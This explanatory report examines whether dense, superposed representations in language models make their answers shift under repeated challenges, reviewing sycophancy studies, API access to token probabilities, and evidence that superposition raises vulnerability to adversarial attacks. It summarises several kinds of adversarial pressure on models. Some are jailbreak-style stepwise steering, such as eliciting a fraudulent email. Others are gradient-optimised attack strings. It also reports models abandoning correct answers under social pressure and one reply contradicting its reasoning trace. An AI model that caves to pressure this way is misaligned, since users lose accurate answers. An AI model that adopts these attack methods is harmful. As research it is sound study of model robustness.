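# Whether Dense Internal Representations in a Language Model Show in Its Outputs under Adversarial Conversational Pressure

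## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that writes a reply one piece at a time, each time taking in the text so far and producing the next piece. Suppose a user asks such a model a factual question and gets the right answer. The user then types "Are you sure?" eight times in a row, and the model gives the same answer each time. Has anything changed inside the model between the first answer and the ninth, and who could tell?

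In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked several models questions and then challenged each answer eight times, with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or to the majority, dismissals and suggested wrong answers, but never with new evidence. They report that Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, changed its answer on 12 per cent of a set of general-knowledge questions when it wrote out its reasoning first, and on 30 per cent when it did not. In most of these conversations, then, the model kept its answer, as it does in the imagined one, and these conversations add nothing to a count of changed answers.

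A language model represents more properties of text than its layers have dimensions, so the representations overlap and can interfere with one another. If they are close together, sustained conversational pressure might shift them before the model changes its answer, and this shift might show in the text or in the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

### From text to text

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token's position. The resulting vector is the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. In a large model, it has thousands of entries.

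Positions exchange information through attention. At each position, the layer compares the activation there with those at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted mixture of the earlier positions' contents. Each "Are you sure?" and the model's last reply therefore produce activations that every later token can use. *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out that the challenge makes the model process its previous answer as new input.

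In the standard design, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations over the original question are the same after the eighth challenge as before the first. The model's weights, which were set in training, don't change either. Any change must therefore occur at the new token positions. Some change there is certain, because the ninth answer follows a longer text than the first. Identifying the effect of pressure therefore requires comparing the pressured conversation with a calm one of the same length on the same subject.

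To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final activation at the last position by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each possible next token *i* thereby gets a score *z*ᵢ, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding unlikely ones. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* documents two such filters for Gemini models. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set value. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the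 process for the next one.

This last step can hide a change in the logits. In an invented example, a model chooses between two answer letters, with a logit of 6 for the right one and 1 for the wrong one. At temperature 1, the right letter has a probability of 99.3 per cent. If eight challenges change the logits to 3 and 2, that probability drops to 73 per cent, but at temperature zero the user sees the same letter both times.

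### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Nobody can read an activation by looking at its thousands of numbers. Researchers usually treat it as a sum of features, meaning properties of the input that the model represents; Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In the common model each feature has a direction *w*ᵢ in the space of activations and a value *f*ᵢ for how strongly it is present, so that the activation is

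*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d *w*_d

Researchers call it superposition when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, so a reading along one direction also picks up some of the other features, an error called interference.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one property named in advance, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is readable from the activations. Shi and colleagues rank this finding near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, because the network may not use that property. A claim near the top requires altering the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

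A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers treat these directions as estimates of the model's features. The estimates call for some caution because, in a result that Shi and colleagues cite, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations.

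### Conversational pressure

Conversational pressure takes two forms, which need separate treatment. In the first, the user repeatedly pushes the model to drop a correct answer or a stated position without giving it new evidence. In the second, the user steers the model step by step, over several turns, towards complying with a request it would otherwise refuse.

Social pressure on a correct answer has been studied more. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, sorts the wordings of this pressure into five types: a bare assertion of an answer, a belief, a conviction ("I am 100% sure"), a claim to expertise, and a claim that everyone consulted agrees. None of these gives a reason that bears on the question itself. People do give some weight to an expert's word, so it is debatable whether a model that gives it a little weight has made a mistake.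 The neutral question "Are you sure?" gives no evidence against an answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the tested models still changed their initial answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases after that question, and in 15 to 34 per cent after an explicit false claim.

*Certainty robustness* explains that a challenged model can keep a right answer, abandon a right answer, correct a wrong one or repeat a wrong one. Researchers use the term sycophancy only for abandoning a right answer, because the model then gives way to the user at the expense of the truth. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* counts these reversals separately and reports rates of 13 to 27.5 per cent under false claims.

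The other part of conversational pressure is repetition. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which researchers asked a model a mathematics question and then sent the same short prompt nine times. With "Are you sure?", the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model, fell from 31.6 per cent to 26.8 per cent at its lowest turn. With "You are wrong", it fell from 31.5 to 19.1. "Think again", which the study ranks as its gentlest prompt, lowered accuracy slightly more than "Are you sure?" did (from 30.3 to 24.6), so how forceful a prompt sounds is only a rough guide to its effect. These figures are weak evidence about answers that a model has good grounds to keep, because the model initially got fewer than a third of the questions right and the change in overall accuracy combines right answers it abandoned with wrong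 answers it corrected.

Stepwise steering aims instead to get a reply that the model ought to refuse. For example, a user who wants a fraudulent email might first ask about the history of email fraud, then about what makes such messages convincing, and then for an example to use in staff training. None of these turns has to contradict the model or assert anything false. There is also no answer key, so someone has to judge whether the model ought to have refused to give the final reply. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, describing their challenges as generic social pressure and not as jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards). *Certainty robustness* suggests that repeated prodding could weaken a model's safeguards as well as its factual answers. That is plausible, but showing it would require an experiment on refusals, because findings about one kind of pressure do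 not necessarily apply to the other.

Both differ from optimised character strings. An attacker makes such a string by searching, often with the model's own gradients, for characters that make a chosen output more likely. The string may be gibberish to a reader and can be sent in a single message. Because the search can exploit any quirk of the network, its success is weak evidence of how ordinary sentences affect activations over eight turns.

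### What an observer can read

Whether anyone could notice a change in the opening case depends on what they can get out of the model.

| Access | What the observer reads | What it could add in the "Are you sure?" case |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The replies, with reasoning text where the provider shows it | Hedging, altered wording, a reversal |
| Repeated samples | Many replies to the same conversation | How often a wrong answer turns up |
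| Top token probabilities | The probability of the chosen token and of a few rivals | A slide from 99 to 73 per cent behind an unchanged letter |
| Full logits | The score of every token in the vocabulary | Movement among tokens too unlikely for the short list |
| Activations | The vectors at every layer and position | Changes that never reach the logits |

Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling is slow. In the invented example, the wrong letter would appear about once in 150 samples before the challenges and about once in four after them. An observer can also have a second model score the replies for confidence or correctness, which adds an interpretation of the text but no further access to the first model.

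Many recent models write reasoning text, also called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and the two can conflict. Li and colleagues print an exchange with Qwen3-32B about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model reaches the correct option, C, in its trace but then gives D in its reply. Someone who saw only the reply would conclude that the model had simply given in to the challenge.

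The main commercial interfaces of 2026 offer little beyond text and repeated samples. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists token probabilities ("logprobs", for logarithms of probabilities) and temperature among the settings to remove whenever a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with it off, and the guide implies that they return token probabilities when they do, but an observer would then be measuring a mode that many users never see. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported getting the probability of the chosen token from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but often getting a server error when they requested two or more candidates.

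Anthropic reveals less about how its Claude models produce their replies. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software ignores requests for token probabilities and returns one reply per request, so collecting several samples takes several requests. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On recent models the thinking field is empty by default, though developers can request a summary written by a different model. That summary may omit a brief sign of doubt in the original reasoning.

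The evidence on Google's models conflicts. Google still documents a setting that returns up to 20 candidate tokens with their probabilities at each step. But when J_Kvt, a developer, asked on the company's forum why this had stopped working (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models", and that this was intended. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message that confirms this. The reply and the error message describe what the service does, so they are stronger evidence than the documentation's list of fields, at least for the third generation. The reply does not establish whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Google's newer Interactions interface also omits the setting by design, as LossFunctionary learned from a forum reply in *Missing logprobs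 support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

The company that runs a closed model can thus read its activations and full logits, as can anyone who downloads an open one. Qwen3-32B was the only model for which Li and colleagues could read the probabilities at the point where the answer letter appears, and they say they cannot do this for proprietary models. In the opening case, the user of a leading commercial model has the nine replies, any further samples they pay for, and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

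### Three links

In this report, "strain" means a measurable difference between a model's activations under pressure and its activations in a matched conversation without pressure. The term has no settled technical meaning in research on language models, and it is meaningful here only once the measure is specified. It should not be taken to imply discomfort or imminent failure. A large difference may be harmless, or may even be how the model represents the user's disagreement.

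With that definition the question splits into three links, and each could fail while the others hold.

If density leads to strain, a model that packs more features into each dimension should shift further under the same pressure. A fair test needs models that differ in density and little else, because a model may also yield for other reasons, most obviously because its training rewarded agreement with users.

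The link from strain to output holds if the shift in activations changes the model's answer, reasoning text or probabilities. To establish this, an experimenter has to change the activations directly and observe the output, because the user's words could affect the activations and the answer separately. The two would then change together even if the shift had no effect on the answer.

The link from output to a detector holds if an observer with a given level of access could recognise the sign and trace it to strain. A hedged ninth answer might come from strain, from a sensible second look at a hard question, or from the length of the conversation. A detector that predicts reversals well could be useful without distinguishing these causes, but its success would not show that density contributed to the reversals.

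## What makes an internal representation dense

Researchers use "dense" for three different properties, only one of which involves crowding. In general computing usage, a dense vector has few zeros. Each token in a language model's vocabulary can be written as a long list of zeros with a single 1. The model replaces this list with a much shorter vector in which almost every number is nonzero. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical lengths of 30,000 to 130,000 for the list and 768 to 8,192 for the vector. All the activations of an ordinary language model are dense in this sense, with or without pressure from a user, so this property cannot distinguish one model or conversation from another.

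People who train sparse autoencoders call a learned direction, or latent, dense if it is active on a large share of tokens. Training is supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, so dense ones look like faults in the method. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 10 per cent of tokens and tested whether dense latents were such faults, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They removed the part of one layer's activations that the dense latents described, then trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents. Removing the part described by an equal number of rarely active latents did not have this effect, which suggests that the dense signals come from the model rather than the training method. Some of them track how far the text is into a sentence or paragraph, and others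 seem to follow the current topic. Such signals may well change over a long argument with a user, but how often a feature is active does not show how many features share a dimension.

For the three links, density means the number of features a layer represents per dimension. A density above one means superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in 2022 in small networks built for the purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models.

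### Reading one feature among many

In short notation, the sum of features described earlier is *h* = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*w*ⱼ. Suppose that a later layer, or a researcher with a probe, wants the value of feature *i*. The simplest method is to multiply *h* by a probe vector *v*ᵢ, entry by entry, and add up the results. Because *h* is a sum, the reading splits into two parts:

*v*ᵢ·*h* = (*v*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*v*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ

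The first part is the signal, which equals *f*ᵢ if *v*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ are the same unit vector. The second part is the interference, to which each other feature contributes its value multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the probe. An inactive feature has a value of zero, so it contributes nothing, however large its overlap. A real network also has a remainder, because no list of features accounts for an activation completely.

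Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that interference can inflate or deflate a feature's reading, depending on whether the overlap is positive or negative. They also show that two features with overlapping directions need not interfere, because interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and the other feature's direction. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" lie at an acute angle, a probe for "cat" can still be at right angles to "happy" and read "cat" perfectly. Such probes can be chosen for two features in two dimensions, but no full set of them exists when features outnumber dimensions.

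### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, a layer with one dimension that has to carry two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. The first has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so the activation is *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. It equals 1 when only the first feature is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are.

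A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A decoder that reads the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*) is right in every case except when both features are active, which happens with probability *p*². Each feature has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of the variance that this decoder leaves unexplained is

*p*² / *p*(1 − *p*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

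That is 11 per cent when each feature is active a tenth of the time and 1 per cent when it is active a hundredth of the time. Recovery becomes almost complete as the features become sparser.

A linear decoder can only scale *h* and add a constant. Because the two features contribute equally to the variation in *h*, even the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are. A low linear probe score therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

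Sharing can still reduce the network's error. If the network used the whole dimension for one feature and always read the other as zero, its expected squared error would be *p*. With sharing and the ReLU decoder, it is 2*p*², so at *p* = 0.1 the error is 0.02 instead of 0.1. The remaining errors all occur on inputs where both features are active. If a conversation activated both features together more often, the readings would get worse even though the weights had not changed.

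A nonlinear decoder cannot always recover the features in such cases. Shi and colleagues also place three feature directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When only one feature is active, a ReLU decoder recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, the directions sum to zero and the activation is the same as when no features are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

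### An estimate of the interference

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and a rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. The figures that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them in a model. Suppose that every feature has a direction of length one, drawn at random in *m* dimensions, and that *k* features are active, each with a value of 1. The overlap between two random directions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√*m*. An active feature receives *k* − 1 such contributions. Since they vary in sign, they partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of

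√((*k* − 1) / *m*)

For *m* = 4,096, a common width, this gives an error of 0.11 when 50 features are active and 0.31 when 400 are, against a true value of 1. Interference can also make absent features look present. If the errors follow a bell curve, one can calculate the largest false reading expected among 100,000 absent features.

| Active features (*k*) | Typical error in reading an active feature | False reading that about one absent feature in 100,000 exceeds |
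|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 1.33 |

In the last row, an absent feature can have a higher reading than a present one. The middle row is probably the most realistic, though the evidence for it is thin. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used, for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, the sparse autoencoder whose average number of active latents per token was closest to 100. That number reflects a choice made in training the autoencoders, so it is not a count of the model's true features.

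The formula for the typical error uses the number of active features, *k*, rather than the number stored, *d*. Storing more features does affect the last column, because it creates more chances of a bad false reading. If every feature has the same chance *p* of being active, *k* is about *pd* and the typical error is about √(*p* × *d/m*), so the error rises with the square root of the density *d/m*. But if a denser model's extra features are very rarely active, *k* hardly increases, and neither does the interference.

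A conversation can change how many features are active together, but not how many the model stores, because the weights and the directions in them stay fixed. Eight rounds of "Are you sure?" might add features for doubt, disagreement and apology to those that the original question activated. The new features might also replace some of the earlier ones, in which case the number of active features, *k*, would not grow. Even if *k* does grow, a small increase has a small effect. Going from 50 active features to 60 raises the typical error from 0.11 to 0.12.

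### Trained directions

The directions a model learns in training are not random. Guha compared every pair of token vectors in the vocabularies of dozens of open models. In many models, most overlaps are close to zero, as they would be for random vectors, but there is a long tail of positive overlaps between related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Guha estimates a model's tolerance for accidental overlap as the average overlap plus two standard deviations. The models fall into two groups, one with a tolerance below 0.1 and the other with a tolerance above 0.2. In the second group, the average overlap itself is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so the vectors are far from perpendicular. Nearly all the models in this group use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, though Guha found exceptions in both groups. Guha acknowledges that extending these findings from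 token vectors to features in the middle layers is still a hypothesis.

In the low-overlap models, the standard formula for random projections greatly underestimates how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space. Guha reduced the formula's prediction error by two orders of magnitude by making the overlap depend on the number of vectors per dimension instead of the number of vectors alone. Training still cannot pack features tightly and avoid interference for the average pair, according to a bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues. For *d* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least (*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1)). With 20 features per dimension, this minimum is 95 per cent of the value for random directions.

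Training can determine which pairs of features overlap. Two features that almost never occur together can share a dimension with little interference, as in the one-dimensional example. Positive overlap may even help when features often occur together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", each of which makes the other easier to read. This overlap doesn't help with "Christmas in July". The random estimate is therefore likely to be too high for familiar combinations of features and may be too low for unusual ones. If pressure affects outputs through interference, the unusualness of the combinations it produces may matter more than their number.

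### The limits of a linear reading

Garg and colleagues distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one: that a model stores features as directions, and that a linear probe can read them back. For a single set of linear probes to read every possible combination of *k* active features to within a fixed error, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of *k*. A nonlinear method, which searches for the smallest set of features that would account for the activation, needs a width that grows only in proportion to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Going from 50 active features to 400 would multiply the required width by roughly 64 for linear probes and roughly 8 for the nonlinear method. For a fixed *k*, both methods allow the number of stored features to grow exponentially with the width, so large-scale superposition is at least mathematically possible.

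The square arises because the probes must work for every combination of active features, including the worst. Vompa shows that if the directions are random and the active features are fixed in advance, a linear reading succeeds with high probability at a width proportional to *k*, again with a logarithmic factor. In simulations with 2 to 24 active features and up to 4,096 stored ones, failure rates were close to the predicted values when failures were rare. Vompa adds that it is unknown how far language models make use of this. An ordinary sentence is more like a combination fixed in advance, but someone who searches for inputs that break the model may find combinations closer to the worst case.

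Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a nonlinear function such as a ReLU to each linear probe does not significantly raise the number of features a layer can store. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where the ReLU was essential, because that example averages over inputs and allows an error whenever both features are active, while the proof allows no such exceptions.

Similarly, a linear decoder can leave most of the features' variance unexplained even when a single reading usually shows whether a feature is active. When independent features with equal variance outnumber dimensions by 20 to 1, the best linear decoder leaves 95 per cent of their variance unexplained on average. Yet in the illustrative estimate with 50 active features, the reading is about 1 for an active feature and about 0 for an absent one, each give or take 0.11, so a threshold of 0.5 usually separates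 them. The unexplained variance comes mostly from small errors on the many inputs where a feature is absent. A network with nonlinear layers can discard these errors, so a linear decoder's poor score is weak evidence that interference is disrupting the network's computation.

### Measuring density in a trained network

Nobody has a list of the features in a real model or their directions, so *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates density from a sparse autoencoder. The paper calculates its measure, ψ, for a layer of *N* neurons as follows.

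1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations and run it over a large sample of inputs.
2. For each latent, add up its activation over the whole sample.
3. Divide by the total for all latents. The result, *p*ᵢ, is the latent's share of all activation.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, which is high when many latents have similar shares and low when a few dominate.
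5. Take the exponential, *F* = e^*H*, which is the effective number of features.
6. Divide by the number of neurons: ψ = *F*/*N*.

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, *F* is 4, and in a layer of two neurons ψ is 2. If one latent takes 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, *F* falls to about 2.6 and ψ to 1.3. Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference, so that a ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

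The researchers tested the measure, ψ, on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 known features into 5 neurons. The values from autoencoders correlated at *r* = 0.94 with reference values from the networks' weights. ψ also showed little superposition in small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, as expected in theory, because the features are active on most inputs. When the researchers narrowed these transformers, ψ rose to about 1 and stayed there, and narrowing them further ruined their performance.

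The only general-purpose language model in the study is Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of the number in Qwen3-32B. Its densest component was an early layer, for which Bereska and colleagues report 10,000 effective features in a caption, or 20 per neuron, but 5,600 in the text, which would be about 11 per neuron. Either figure would mean heavy superposition, but the unexplained, almost twofold difference suggests that the measure is not yet precise. They list models with billions of parameters as future work.

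Shi and colleagues propose a different measure, the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that a decoder of a given type can recover to within a given tolerance, divided by the number of dimensions. In the one-dimensional example, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, provided the features are sparse enough, and 0 with a linear decoder if the tolerance is below one half. This measure is closer to what density ought to mean, because it counts a feature only if a decoder can recover it. But it requires knowing the features' directions, which researchers would first have to estimate in a language model.

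The two measures can give very different results. Bereska and colleagues mention a network that might use 1,000 interpretable features but have only 50 effective ones, because most are rarely active. If its layer had 100 neurons, ψ would be 0.5, which by their reading means no superposition, while the packing degree could be as high as 10. Rare features add little to ψ, even though they are the ones a network can most easily store in superposition. On the other hand, computing ψ doesn't require choosing a tolerance or decoder, and ψ gives more weight to features in use.

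### What can distort the measures

The oldest sign of superposition is a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common. According to the blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 found short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. But neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, when every feature has its own dimension. For example, if two features each lie along the axis of one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and do not interfere. Shi and colleagues cite work in which random initialization produced polysemantic neurons in networks that had more than enough dimensions for their features.

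The blog post adds cases in which neurons seem polysemantic because the researcher is looking for the wrong features. A small network can multiply *x* by *y* using neurons that respond to *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Someone looking for *x* and *y* would call these neurons polysemantic, although the network needs only two dimensions for the problem. Features might also not be directions, or the network might store memorised items as something like a binary code. The post's author knows of no concrete demonstration in a real model and suspects that superposition does cause a substantial fraction of polysemanticity. Bereska and colleagues give one practical reason to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. Dropout, a training method that switches neurons off at random, is known to make neurons more polysemantic, but in their networks it cut the number of effective features by up to half.

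Words with several meanings cause a subtler error. If a neuron responds to "bank" in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers, it may have compressed two concepts, or it may just be responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the shared word produced more overlap in neuron activity than the shared meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

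Sparse autoencoders do not remove this problem. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents active on words with more than one sense failed to distinguish the senses, and for GPT-2 a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same proportion. One latent responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, among them "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. A word's form is a legitimate feature, and Ait Hou and Hwa accept that the model may need to represent it before resolving its meaning, but they object to counting it as evidence of compressed concepts. Their correction reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, a figure they call conservative. The finding also affects comparisons between conversations. If the pressured version contains "sure" and "wrong" eight times and the calm one never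 does, part of any difference in activations will come from the words themselves.

The choice of autoencoder can change ψ more than either of these. Researchers decide how large the dictionary is, and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The millions of features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet are therefore weaker evidence of superposition than Guha suggests, who treats them as direct evidence because the model has far fewer dimensions. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several latents. When Bereska and colleagues checked for this in small networks with 64 hidden neurons, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on active latents was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept rising through every size they tried. Standard autoencoders may also undercount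 features, because they read them almost linearly and, as Vompa argues, may miss those that the model packs more densely than a linear reading allows.

Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using ψ only to compare networks under identical settings. Using it this way, they showed that adversarial training raises the number of effective features in some image classifiers and lowers it in others. A test of whether density leads to strain would need the same autoencoder recipe and the same text for each model. The text matters because ψ depends on which latents are active, so it could differ between a pressured conversation and a calm one even though the model's weights and density are the same in both. That difference would be one measure of strain.

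## Whether density makes a model easier to push off course

A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows, give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and after more than a decade of work they still disagree about why such examples exist. One proposed explanation is superposition. If it is right, it might also apply to a language model under pressure from a user. The argument has four steps:

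1. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another.
2. An attacker can choose an input for which many small interferences add up instead of cancelling.
3. A denser model has more overlaps to exploit, so it is easier to push to a wrong output.
4. Conversational pressure should therefore shift a denser model's activations further.

The "superposition-vulnerability hypothesis," as Bereska and colleagues call it, is that superposition makes networks easier to attack. Nearly all the evidence concerns this hypothesis, and most of it comes from very small networks or image classifiers. Linking density to strain requires extending the hypothesis to conversation, and the argument for that extension is by analogy.

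### How small interferences add up

In the earlier estimate for a layer of 4,096 dimensions, 50 active features produced a typical reading error of 0.11. Each of the 49 interfering features has a typical overlap of 1/64 with the feature being read, and the error is small because these overlaps vary in sign and mostly cancel. If an attacker could choose the 49 features so that all their overlaps had the same sign, the error would be 49/64, or 0.77, against a true value of 1.

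*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) describes how superposition can make a small network easier to attack. It lists how strongly each input feature affects the network's output for the first feature. Without superposition, the list is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it is something like (1, *ε*, −*ε*, *ε*, …), where *ε* is a small overlap between features. An attacker can raise the inputs with positive entries and lower those with negative ones, so that every change increases the first output.

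A rough calculation shows where density comes in. Suppose the attacker may change all *d* features, but the squares of the changes must add up to no more than *b*². The most damaging choice makes each change proportional to its entry in the list, and the output then moves by *b* times the length of the list. For random directions in *m* dimensions the squared overlaps average 1/*m*, so the largest possible movement is about

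*b* × √(1 + *d*/*m*)

It would be *b* without any overlap, and is about 4.6*b* with 20 features per dimension. The calculation leaves out the ReLU, which removes some small interferences, and assumes the attacker can adjust every feature separately. It does illustrate how attacks differ from ordinary inputs, since an attacker can use every feature, including those that text rarely activates and that otherwise do little harm.

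### Evidence from toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. They changed the inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's length and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain such examples without it.

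Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment. They trained 30 networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied the superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the training data. When they repeated the 2022 attack, which calculates the most effective change from the network's weights, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. Their main results use a different attack, which follows the gradient of the network's error. Vulnerability again rose with density, but it dipped where the networks had arranged their features in opposite pairs, so two networks of similar density can differ in vulnerability because of how their features are arranged.

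Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of density. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs would hide that effect rather than create it, because inputs with fewer active features give an attack fewer open paths through the ReLUs.

They also tested whether making a network more robust lowers its density. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. Average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their density alone would predict, which is more evidence that the arrangement of features matters.

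Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task with a known right answer. The network compresses an input containing evidence for several classes into a few dimensions, then names the class with the most evidence. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right answer, which is recomputed from the altered input. When the network had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes without adding dimensions steadily reduced accuracy under attack.

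Other researchers repeated these toy experiments in 2026 and found the same trend. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 100 per cent with two classes to 18.7 per cent with eight, compared with 98.7 and 11.1 per cent in the original experiments. The two sets of experiments differed in training time and details of the attack, so the shared trend matters more than the differences in the numbers.

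Stevinson and colleagues also derived the most damaging change from the network's weights and compared it with the changes found by a standard attack. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, compared with zero for random changes. This match is less impressive than it sounds because the networks are linear, and in a linear network the gradient that the attack follows is nearly the same as the derived optimum. Random changes are also an easy baseline to beat. In the replication, random changes that happened to fool the network had a similarity of 0.64 in the smallest networks. The experiment that varied the number of classes per dimension is better evidence that density matters.

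Attacks also carried over between separately trained networks when their features had similar arrangements. An attack made for one network worked on another 5 per cent of the time when the features in the training data were independent, and 98 per cent of the time when correlations between features forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. An attacker might therefore be able to exploit overlaps without seeing the target network if a similar one is available.

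### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, image classifiers with much the same design as language models, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. In one example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In models without the narrow layer, stronger regularisation (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

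These correlations are evidence that overlap affects the form an attack takes, but the same experiments give little support for the idea that denser classifiers are easier to attack. Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' robustness to attack was low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. Robustness may have been too low at every width for any effect of density to show. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in their controlled settings, and that it may be a secondary factor elsewhere.

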